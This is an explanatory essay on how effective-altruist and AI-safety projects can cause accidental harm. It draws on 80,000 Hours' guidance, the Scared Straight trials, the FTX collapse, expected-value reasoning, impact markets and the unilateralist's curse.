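# Downside risk and accidental harm in effective-altruist and AI-safety projects

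## What accidental harm is and how a project can cause it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good, and who direct their money or careers accordingly. Many work on global health or farm animals. Others work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. People in the movement have long worried that projects like these can backfire, and they usually call this accidental harm. *Accidental harm*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines it as harm resulting from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good.

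A related term, downside risk, means the chance that something meant to do good will have bad effects. It applies before anyone acts, so a founder can list a project's downside risks in advance. Accidental harm is harm that happens later, often because nobody identified the risk beforehand. Neither term implies that the project was a mistake overall. A vaccination drive that gives a few people a bad reaction has done some harm but may still be an excellent idea.

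### Harm compared with what?

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has probably the best-known treatment of the subject, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel first published in 2018. They measure harm by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. In their example, a first-year medical student finds a badly injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and takes charge. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees this and doesn't call. The student's first aid may well help a little, but their counterfactual impact is negative because the patient would otherwise have had an experienced doctor.

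Even this simple case is complicated, because the ambulance can now go to somebody in a worse state. More importantly for judging real projects, the harm is invisible, since onlookers see the student bandaging the wound but not the ambulance that would otherwise have come.

80,000 Hours describes six ways a project can cause accidental harm: poor judgement, reputational damage, diverted resources, lock-in, crowding out, and other coordination problems. It excludes bad luck after a sound decision and the possibility that the problem was not worth solving.

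### Poor judgement

The most obvious way for a project to cause accidental harm is to take on something difficult and make a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. 80,000 Hours cites its own early years as an example. It hired too fast, put marketing ahead of having a service people wanted, and tried to do too much at once, though it thinks most of these errors only slowed it down.

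A good idea can suffer if its advocate alienates the people who need to adopt it. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit dropped sharply. He then fell out with his colleagues, who came to see him as a crank and demoted him, and the hospital gave up handwashing. Thousands of patients died of infection before later researchers proved him right. 80,000 Hours thinks better communication might have prevented much of this. That seems a little harsh on Semmelweis, since his colleagues had seen the infection rate fall.

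Newcomers also misjudge what is safe to say. An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a standard example, but the information need not be technical. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may publicize the danger so that governments prepare, and the publicity may give the idea to people who would use it. AI-safety researchers similarly worry that their insights will also make AI systems more capable. These mistakes are hard to learn from because a reckless disclosure that nobody happens to exploit looks just like a harmless one.

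### Scared Straight

80,000 Hours' favourite example of a harmful social programme is "Scared Straight", which comes from outside effective altruism and whose harm researchers measured. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began giving aggressive talks about prison life to visiting teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The talks were meant to deter them from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 young delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards, and over 30 jurisdictions copied the programme.

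The film-makers had no control group. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials that did, with 946 participants in eight US states. Researchers in each trial assigned young people to a prison programme or to nothing, at random or by a near-random rule such as alternation. Seven of the trials reported the share of each group that got into trouble again, variously counting arrests, police contacts and court cases. The table shows six of them:

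| Trial | Participants | After the prison programme | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 (visit without counselling) | 160 across four groups | 36% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% |

In New Jersey, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison stayed out of trouble for six months, so the documentary's 94% is not very impressive.

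Petrosino and colleagues pooled these six trials with the seventh, a second Michigan study that found very little difference between the groups. They estimated that the programme multiplied the odds of offending by 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). At that ratio, if 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one.

The trials are small and old, the last from 1992, and some were flawed. In New Jersey, only eight of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers followed the random assignment. Dropping that trial lowers the odds ratio to 1.47, which is still barely statistically significant (confidence interval 1.03 to 2.11). No one knows why a few hours in a prison would cause crime. Brutal talks are probably not the full explanation, because the 1967 Michigan programme was a tour with no talk and had one of the worst results.

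*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis, however, found no significant overall effect (a standardised difference of 0.10) across 13 studies of 1,536 young people. It had a broader scope, which included programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, studies without random assignment, self-reported offences, and outcomes such as attitudes to crime, which did improve. Its result is a good reason not to say that every programme of this type causes crime, but it does little to show that prison visits are harmless, because the randomised evidence on officially recorded offending still points towards harm from them.

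The programme looked good to the people involved in it, which ought to worry anyone running a project. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported it. In California, the participants' attitudes improved on all eight measures while more of them got arrested. When the California results came out, officials ended the evaluation but kept the programme.

### Reputation and the collapse of FTX

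Scared Straight harmed its participants and their victims. A project can also harm other people's projects in the same field if outsiders take its failings as typical and start to treat everyone else in it differently.

A project can damage its field's reputation without causing a scandal. 80,000 Hours imagines an enthusiast who pitches a new cause to every millionaire who might be interested, without having thought through the obvious objections. The donors say no and are then less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea, who may be much better prepared. Mediocre research can do the same damage more slowly, because people tend to judge a field by its typical output, and in a very small field any paper might be the first one that a promising student reads. But 80,000 Hours also warns against perfectionism, and thinks that work which has passed peer review at a respected journal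 is probably fine to publish.

The largest case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was practising effective altruism by making money to give away. Prosecutors charged him with fraud that December, and a jury convicted him the following year. The fraud was not accidental, but it also harmed people who had no part in it and only worked on causes he had endorsed.

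That damage was fairly bad within the movement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 members in December 2022. According to its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than respondents remembered it being before the collapse. The survey also found that 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. The respondents were volunteers, mostly quite committed ones, and anybody who had already left in disgust was unlikely to respond. Memory is also unreliable. When Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked again a year later, people remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than respondents had reported at the time. Satisfaction had nonetheless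 fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77.

Few people outside the effective altruism movement connected it with FTX's collapse. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up from June 2023, includes a survey of university students in which only 13 of the 233 who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities polled about 5,600 US adults and estimated that only 1–2% understood what effective altruism was. Of those, 65–70% viewed it positively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower, but this comparison rests on perhaps a hundred people or fewer, and people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways.

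The behavioural data look worse than the opinion polls. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) collects figures from the movement's own organisations. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, fell by around 70%. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. By September 2023, the number of people donating through EA Funds, a set of pooled charitable funds, was roughly 20% lower than a year earlier.

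Damage to reputation can't be assumed to explain all of these losses. FTX's own foundation, a major funder, disappeared at the same time, other controversies followed within months, and a publicity campaign for a book had raised interest in the movement shortly before the crash. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. But the losses seem to have been concentrated among people close enough to the movement to join or fund it, and a poll of the general public would mostly miss these people.

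### Lock-in and earning to give

Bankman-Fried's version of altruism was called "earning to give". When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted this approach, encouraging people to take well-paid jobs, especially in finance, and donate much of the money to effective charities. It thought this was a good option but was not confident that it was the best one. However, the idea easily attracted publicity, which 80,000 Hours accepted. It has since stated several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still believe this is its top recommendation.

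Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Most people who hear of an organisation will only give it a moment's attention, so they never revise their first impression. Journalists rely on what earlier journalists wrote. A stated position attracts people who already agree with it, and they entrench it further. Inside the organisation, it is painful to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, even when everyone can see that things aren't working. Simplification makes lock-in worse. "Some people should consider earning to give" became "everyone should", and later, among some who had heard the correction, "no one should".

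Founders make these choices when they know least and when the field is small enough for one organisation to set its direction. Nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. The effect can also be good, if the first founder is more careful than the next one would have been.

### Money, people and attention

A project that does some good can still be harmful on balance if its staff and donations would otherwise have gone to something better. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is greatest when the people promoting a project are unusually good at selling it or exaggerate its impact, when donors can't tell good projects from bad ones, and when the money would have gone to good causes anyway. It suggests comparing a project with a plausible alternative use of the same funds. In international development, people often use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as that baseline. Donors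 and job applicants provide some protection because they judge for themselves whether a project is any good, but a charismatic founder weakens that protection.

Senior people's time is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear in any budget. The usual example is Intentional Insights, an outreach organisation that wanted to be part of effective altruism. Organisers in the movement thought its marketing was spammy and its influence harmful. They thought one of the larger harms was the time that senior staff elsewhere spent trying to persuade it to stop, when experienced managers were already scarce.

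A project can also do harm just by existing or being announced. Crowding out happens when other people see that somebody has taken on a problem and leave it alone. 80,000 Hours believes it delayed others in the movement from starting similar research on careers. This is fine if the existing project does the job well, and worst if it never really gets going. Several people told 80,000 Hours that they had decided against founding a local group because one already existed, and the existing group then went quiet. People also commonly make the opposite mistake, when someone capable sees a gap but waits for someone better who never comes.

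The remaining coordination problems grow with the number of people involved. Each new person adds to the time the others spend coordinating, and trust is harder to maintain among people who don't know each other. Open conflict discourages people from joining. Acting alone despite colleagues' doubts leads to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

### Fragile fields

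None of these risks is equally serious everywhere. A fragile field is a young or disputed one whose reputation or direction a single project can damage. 80,000 Hours expects unintended harm to be concentrated in fields where:

- there is no established reputation or direction yet
- feedback is poor, so people can't tell whether they are succeeding
- experts disagree and the problem is hard to measure, which leads outsiders to judge it by the people working on it
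- an opposing group could use one project's mistakes against everyone
- sensitive information could do damage if it got out
- things are already going unusually well, so that a random shock is more likely to make them worse

Global health is relatively safe on this view because the field is enormous, almost everyone accepts it as legitimate, and its workers can often measure whether they have succeeded. One bad malaria charity will not discredit the fight against malaria. Policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate. The features that attract effective altruists to a problem also make mistakes more harmful. Setting back an important cause is worse than setting back a trivial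 one, and each newcomer to a neglected field has more influence over its direction.

These are judgements from experience, not measurements, and "relatively safe" covers only the kinds of damage on the list. In December 2024 Vasco Grilo asked on the EA Forum whether GiveWell, which recommends global-health charities, might have made a billion dollars of harmful grants by increasing factory farming. Whether or not the argument is right, a charity can measure the lives it saves very accurately and still leave out an effect it never thought to count.

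## Weighing possible harm against expected benefit

After identifying how a project could do harm, someone still has to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose a journalist asks an AI-safety researcher for an interview. The interview could bring money and talented people into the field, but it could also make the subject look like science fiction or interest powerful people in building AI faster.

People in this position tend to take one of four attitudes. An unconcerned researcher does the interview, reasoning that worrying about every good deed would paralyse everyone. A harm-avoiding researcher declines on seeing any way it could go wrong. A compliant researcher checks for risks because responsible people do, and hopes not to find any. A researcher who goes purely by expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome, good or bad, by its probability and adds up the results. This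 researcher goes ahead if the total is higher than the expected value of what would happen otherwise.

The other three attitudes all have problems. A quick check is enough for most decisions and only major ones need long thought, so people don't have to choose between ignoring risks and agonising over them. Declining an interview also has effects, since the journalist may interview somebody worse. Compliance may well lead to the right decision, but people who see caution as paperwork will be slightly less cautious than they should be. Someone who cares about the total effect will be glad to discover that the interview would do harm, because they can now prevent it.

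Half an hour's thought may be enough to weigh harm against benefit without a formal calculation, and it may produce a safer plan, such as giving written answers that trusted colleagues have read first. But judging a project purely by its expected value assumes that causing harm is no worse than failing to prevent it.

### First, do no harm

Many people reject that assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, consequentialists think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. Without the distinction, nobody could object to bombing civilians if it would reduce total deaths in a war.

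MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, discuss a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the incoming tide, and the only route is a narrow path with someone on it who can't get out of the way. Most people think you must not run her over, even though the five will die. MacAskill and Mogensen say we need two principles to explain this. Reasons against doing harm must be stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. The second principle matters more for altruistic projects, which often help some people at the risk of harming others.

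They then apply these principles to everyday life, with absurd results. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore which child is born. That child may grow up to cause a fatal car crash, or to prevent one, and will probably have children too. You have no idea whether your trip will lead to more deaths or more rescues, but if deaths you cause count for more than deaths you prevent, you should stay at home and do as little as possible for the rest of your life. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, mention the obvious reply, that unforeseeable benefits are just as likely as unforeseeable harms, and the answer to it, that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm.

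MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way to avoid paralysis is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The problem is less severe for a founder, whose realistic alternative is another job. That job would also have endless unforeseeable effects, so the paralysis argument gives little reason to prefer either one. It is a good argument against an absolute ban on risking harm, but a founder can still give extra weight to the harms they foresee.

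### A worked example

Take an invented project with an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm.

| Version of the project | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | +2 |
| The chance of harm is 25% | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 | 0 |
| Harm counts double | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 | −4 |
| A reliable test, costing 1, comes first | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | +7 |
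| No test, but the founder can stop after 5 units of harm | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | +7 |

The project is a much worse bet than its 80% chance of success suggests. A small increase in the chance of harm would cancel its expected benefit, and anyone who gives harm more than 4/3 the weight of benefit should refuse it.

The test changes this because a founder who learns that the project would do harm can drop it, and gets 0 instead of −30. This adds 6 to the expected value, and running the test subtracts 1. The disagreement about "first, do no harm" also no longer matters, because there is no harm left to weigh more heavily. Real tests are less reliable, but one that caught the harm only half the time, with no false alarms, would still raise the expected value to +4. With these numbers, a reliable test is worth running whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 3%. Trivial decisions don't need one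 because the possible harm is too small to justify testing.

Being able to reverse a decision has much the same value as a test. A founder who can start small, notice the damage and stop will lose 5 units instead of 30. This is why 80,000 Hours advises against steps that risk lock-in, such as a big media campaign or rapid growth. It thinks people are more likely to overestimate than underestimate the value of growth, because the benefits are usually more tangible than the downsides.

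### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

If one option might set back a whole field and the others would not, 80,000 Hours advises dropping it and choosing the most promising of the rest. Suppose the founder has a safe alternative worth +1.5. The risky project is worth +2 if its chance of harm is 20%, but only +1.2 if the chance is 22%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented harm that precisely.

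But uncertainty alone doesn't justify this advice. If the chance of harm is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, the project is still worth +2 on average. The advice only makes sense if people tend to be too optimistic.

Regression to the mean is one reason to expect optimistic errors. The top option on a list is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the person ranking it overestimated it by an unusually large amount. Suppose nine projects would each do one unit of harm, and a founder's estimates of their value range from −5 to +3. Even if the estimates are correct on average, the founder will launch the project that looks like +3 and do harm.

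Safe options are also overrated for this reason. But damage to reputation or trust is especially hard to estimate, so risky projects probably deserve a larger discount. The discount only moves an estimate towards the field's average, so if most projects in the field do some good, the best-looking one probably does too.

Some people go further and argue that founders overlook harms more often than benefits. They point to confirmation bias, and to the tendency of most complex systems to suffer when someone interferes with them at random. The second point suggests that many projects do harm, not that people misjudge them. Other biases, such as a preference for the status quo, work in the opposite direction. Without measurements it is hard to know which are stronger, and the answer probably varies between people. Founders can correct for a known bias when they calculate expected value. A founder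 who habitually underestimates harm could treat the 20% as 25%, and would then see no reason to go ahead.

Several of 80,000 Hours' other precautions can help catch such errors. It warns against choosing one goal and pursuing it aggressively at the expense of things harder to measure. For example, when British hospitals faced a penalty for waits of over four hours, some asked ambulance drivers to go more slowly. It suggests considering plans from several points of view and favouring those that look good from most of them, or very good from one and roughly neutral from the rest. It generally recommends working in a field for one to three years before leading anything high-stakes, though it allows exceptions in emergencies such as COVID-19. It also thinks it is almost never a good idea to do something dishonest or seriously harmful "for the greater good".

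### The heavy left tail

Effective altruists often say that the best projects do many times more good than typical ones, so a funder can tolerate many failures in the search for a few great successes. This works well if failures only waste money. But Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that altruism also has a heavy left tail, meaning that projects can, in rare cases, do enormous harm.

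One argument is that anyone pursuing a huge goal might crowd out a more competent person who would have achieved it, causing harm as large as the success would have been. Another is that a project's effect is typically the product of many factors, and multiplication produces extreme values. This is weaker support for a left tail of extreme harms, since multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. But if one factor is negative, the harm can be as extreme as the benefit.

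If they are right, funders cannot judge a type of project by its best example, or even by most of its examples. When 99 in every 100 projects of some kind each do 1 unit of good and the other does 200 units of harm, the average project does about 1 unit of harm. Yet a funder who reviewed 50 of them would more likely than not find no harmful ones.

The possibility of enormous harm does not mean that altruists should generally do less. If equally enormous benefits are equally common, the two cancel out. To make a general case for caution, Kokotajlo and Oprea would have to show that the enormous harms outweigh the enormous benefits, but their arguments mostly show that such harms are possible. Those arguments make a much better case for research into harms. A test is worth more when it can prevent a larger harm, and preventing a disaster that someone else would have caused could be among the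 best things an altruist does. The possibility of enormous harm is also a reason for caution about particular projects, when such harm is plausible and no test would reveal it in time.

### The odds that funders give

The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants to projects that aim to improve the far future, which effective altruists who call themselves longtermists consider a top priority. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) appealed for donations to the fund. In the discussion that followed, one of the fund's grantmakers admitted they could not promise that a donation would do more good than harm. They doubted that any longtermist project could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive, but warned readers not to trust the exact numbers.

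Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic, tends to think the chance that an AI project does good is only just above half, counting effects over billions of years. In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether people could be reasonably confident that their AI projects would help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied. He said that giving out bed nets would also come close to 50/50 if you counted its effects on all future generations. When Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for some technical work over the next few decades, Karnofsky agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the scope gets smaller.

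In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) tentatively estimates a 60% chance that AI-safety work has been net positive so far.

These odds aren't enough to decide whether to fund something, because they leave out the size of the effects. The invented project has an 80% chance of doing good but an expected value of only +2, while a project with a 51% chance of +1,000 and a 49% chance of −1,000 has an expected value of +20.

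Small advantages can also add up. If a funder makes 100 independent grants of equal size, each with a 60% chance of doing good, the good grants have about a 97% chance of outnumbering the bad. If each grant has only a 51% chance of doing good, that figure falls to 54%, and the funder would need about 10,000 grants to raise it to 98%. Karnofsky made a similar point, saying that doing far more of every type of AI-safety work would probably have better odds than 51 to 49.

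The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker found this less reassuring. Real grants depend on shared assumptions, so they can fail together, and a single terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones. At the time, the fund had not tracked its failures well enough for the grantmaker to name its ten worst grants.

### Paying for success

A funder can also encourage harmful projects through the way it pays for good ones. In an impact market, funders pay for good work after it has happened. The simplest version, described in Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022), is basically a prize that a funder offers for things it likes. In fuller versions, investors pay for a project at the start in return for a certificate, which they hope to sell to a funder if the project goes well.

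Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, object that impact markets reward success but do not charge for harm. A certificate for a project that causes a catastrophe is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that simply fails. If a project has a 10% chance of producing certificates worth $1 million, investors should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for them today, even if everyone agrees that the project has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

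Funders could refuse to pay more than a project seemed worth before anyone knew the result. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt this would be enough. A gamble that has paid off looks less reckless in hindsight, and a certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer, so careful funders can't offset a careless one. Commenters suggested that founders post collateral or buy insurance against harm. Both ideas would help, but too large a deposit would deter good but risky projects, and founders would have to buy the insurance at the start, when few expect to sell a certificate.

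Impact Markets, a team that was building such a market, replied that prize contests already have this flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. It argued that a funder who expects one grant in ten to succeed could do a tenth of the work, and that investors would find projects the funder had never heard of. The team could also delete certificates or shut down the site. Limited liability similarly lets shareholders keep the profits from a gamble and walk away from the worst losses, and few people want to abolish it. These replies are good for ordinary projects but less convincing for AI or dangerous viruses, because a few decades of harmless prizes are little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

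### When caution does harm

80,000 Hours worries that its warnings about accidental harm could themselves do harm by discouraging people from starting valuable projects. It expects cautious people, who need the warnings least, to take them most seriously. Few people work on the problems it considers most pressing, so each one who gives up may be hard to replace. If careful founders withdraw while reckless ones carry on, the average project will also get worse.

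Excessive caution is hard to detect because nobody sees the benefits of a project that never happened. Refusing the hypothetical project forgoes 2 units of expected value, or 7 if the founder could have tested it first. Schmied, however, sees some overconfidence in discussions of AI safety and thinks it may bias people towards action. Excessive caution and overconfidence could both be problems, since they affect different people.

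80,000 Hours advises that someone who already has the training, competence and contacts to manage the risks in a field should probably take on the dangerous projects that others should leave alone.

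## Deciding when others could act or object

A founder who has weighed a project's possible harms and decided to go ahead should ask why nobody else has done it already. 80,000 Hours recommends this to anyone who thinks they have found a neglected approach in a fragile field. They may have spotted a real gap, or more experienced people may have considered the idea and decided against it for a good reason.

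When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, harmful projects happen too often, because the most optimistic of them decides whether to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to pay more than the item is worth. The paper illustrates the problem with Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Plenty of other people could have done the same at the time. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

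### How the curse works

Suppose N people are each deciding whether to do the same project. Nobody knows its true value, V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so nobody is biased towards action.

If the project is harmful, V is negative, and a person goes ahead only if their error is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. One person then holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody does the harmful project is therefore:

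1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would do the harmful project 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one person does it is 49.9% in a group of four, 57.8% in a group of five, and 82% in a group of ten. Each person is as likely to go ahead as before, but a larger group has more people who might make a large enough mistake.

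The curse is worst for projects that are only slightly harmful. With five people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 84% for a project worth −0.5, but only 11% for one worth −2. The lower figure is only partly reassuring, because the chance depends on the size of the harm relative to people's errors in estimating it, and they may misjudge an unprecedented catastrophe by a very wide margin.

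### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who are acting for the common good, and who could each act alone, should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for people to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. However, they may not know who else is considering the project, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. If the project is to publish something dangerous, sharing the details could itself be an information hazard.

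Someone who can't consult the others can raise their threshold for acting. Their decision only matters if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case everyone else has presumably judged the project harmful. That is evidence against it, so a slightly positive estimate isn't enough. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of projects also follow a standard normal distribution, and that everyone knows this and uses the same threshold. They calculate that the best threshold is then 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of doing the harmful project from 49.9% to 8.8%, but the group also misses a good project worth +1 about 6% of the time.

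Few people could work out such a threshold in practice, and even perfect reasoning only partly reduces the risk. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 15 scientists who must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist's judgement is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their own judgement, a bad paper is published 99% of the time. If they all take into account what they can infer from the others' silence, this falls to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to 1.7%.

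The third remedy is to let the group decide. People can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them alone, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or, if its members can't communicate, each imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

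The choice of rule matters a lot. The table shows how often five people would make each kind of mistake:

| Rule | They do a harmful project (V = −1) | They miss a good project (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| The majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A majority vote does well because most of the group would have to make the same mistake. Requiring everyone to agree reverses the unilateralist's curse, since the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

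### When people make the same mistake

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is rarely true of people in the same field, because they read the same papers and trust the same experts. If all five people made exactly the same error, the chance of doing the harmful project would be 15.9% whether one of them decided or all of them voted. The curse would disappear, and voting would no longer reduce the risk.

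Real groups are somewhere in between. If half the variance in people's errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five does the harmful project falls from 57.8% to about 41%, while the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3.1% to about 11%. Voting is still much safer than letting each person act alone, but agreement among five close colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among five people whose errors are independent. A founder would learn more by asking people who get their information from different places.

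### A rule for consulting others

80,000 Hours has a simpler rule of thumb. Founders should discuss the project with other informed people in the field and try to agree on its value. If a significant minority still thinks the project would do significant harm, the founders should drop it.

The rule depends on the difference between a harmful project and a useless one. Some people will always be unexcited about an idea, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is little reason to stop, especially if they haven't thought about it for long. It recommends giving more weight to people who have judged similar cases well and to those who are confident that the harm would be serious. It also thinks people can follow their own unusual views in private discussions and small tests, where mistakes do little harm.

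80,000 Hours doesn't say how large a significant minority is. Suppose any two of the five people can stop a project if both expect it to do more than 1 unit of harm. The harmful project goes ahead about 15% of the time, and the group misses the good one only 0.5% of the time. A majority vote stops more harmful projects but misses about six times as many good ones. The two-person rule seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary projects, though it is probably too permissive when the harm could be catastrophic.

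The minority who can stop a project should be a share of the group, however, not a fixed number of people. With a fixed number, the founders who consulted most widely would be the least likely to go ahead. If a founder asked 50 people and let any two of them stop a project, the founder would lose the good one nearly a third of the time.

### Useful dissenters

A lot of progress has come from people who ignored their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among these people. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example and concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone in history had followed their principle.

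"The Unilateralist's Curse" responds to the objection that acting alone has historically done more good than harm. It suggests that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. It also argues that the curse could be real even if the objection is correct. If people used to be far too deferential, for instance to the Church, a tendency to act too often would have brought them closer to the right level of deference. This is a fair defence of the theory, but founders still have to work out whether their own field is too timid or too bold.

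*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that people are still too timid in most areas because they conform by instinct, are loyal to their friends, and risk anything from lost funding to prison if they dissent. A general principle of conformity would add to this pressure. The post recommends that anyone who wants to stop a project argue that it would cause some specific harm, which is good advice whether or not the curse is common.

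Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure to conform may now be weak in science, which gives prizes for originality and for being first. There is also some experimental evidence that people act alone too readily. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. People usually went ahead when the project looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They became more cautious only when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad result. However, the experiments used hypothetical scenarios and economic games, which can't recreate what a whistleblower has to lose.

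Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whose hospital gave up handwashing, is another of the post's useful dissenters. His colleagues seem to have thought handwashing was pointless, not that it would kill patients, so 80,000 Hours' rule would not have stopped him. He could also test the idea on his own unit and stop if infections rose, which Austin could not do with the rabbits.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch those side effects. Investors similarly want entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as they tend to be for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas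 and new technologies. This seems about right, so a founder can be bolder if somebody else will have a chance to catch the mistake.

### Whose judgement counts?

Everyone in the model wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts, but real objectors may have different values or interests to protect. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that many people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in what the papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would do harm. The same commenter thought the curse applies better to effective altruists, since similar ideas of the common good brought them together. That is probably true, but people with similar values are also likely to make similar mistakes.

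It is also unclear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider the people who could do the project, because they are easy to identify. That group leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the skills for it, which biases the vote towards action. It also leaves out people who couldn't do the project but would be affected by it. If two of three capable people are in favour and millions of others expect to suffer, a two-to-one vote isn't very reassuring. But it may be unfair to give a vote to someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

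Widening the group might have changed the answer for Ellsberg, since many members of the public would have wanted to read the Pentagon Papers. Being able to choose the group is useful but easy to abuse, because a founder can usually find some group that agrees with them. Choosing whom to ask before hearing any answers would help prevent this.

### Horsepox

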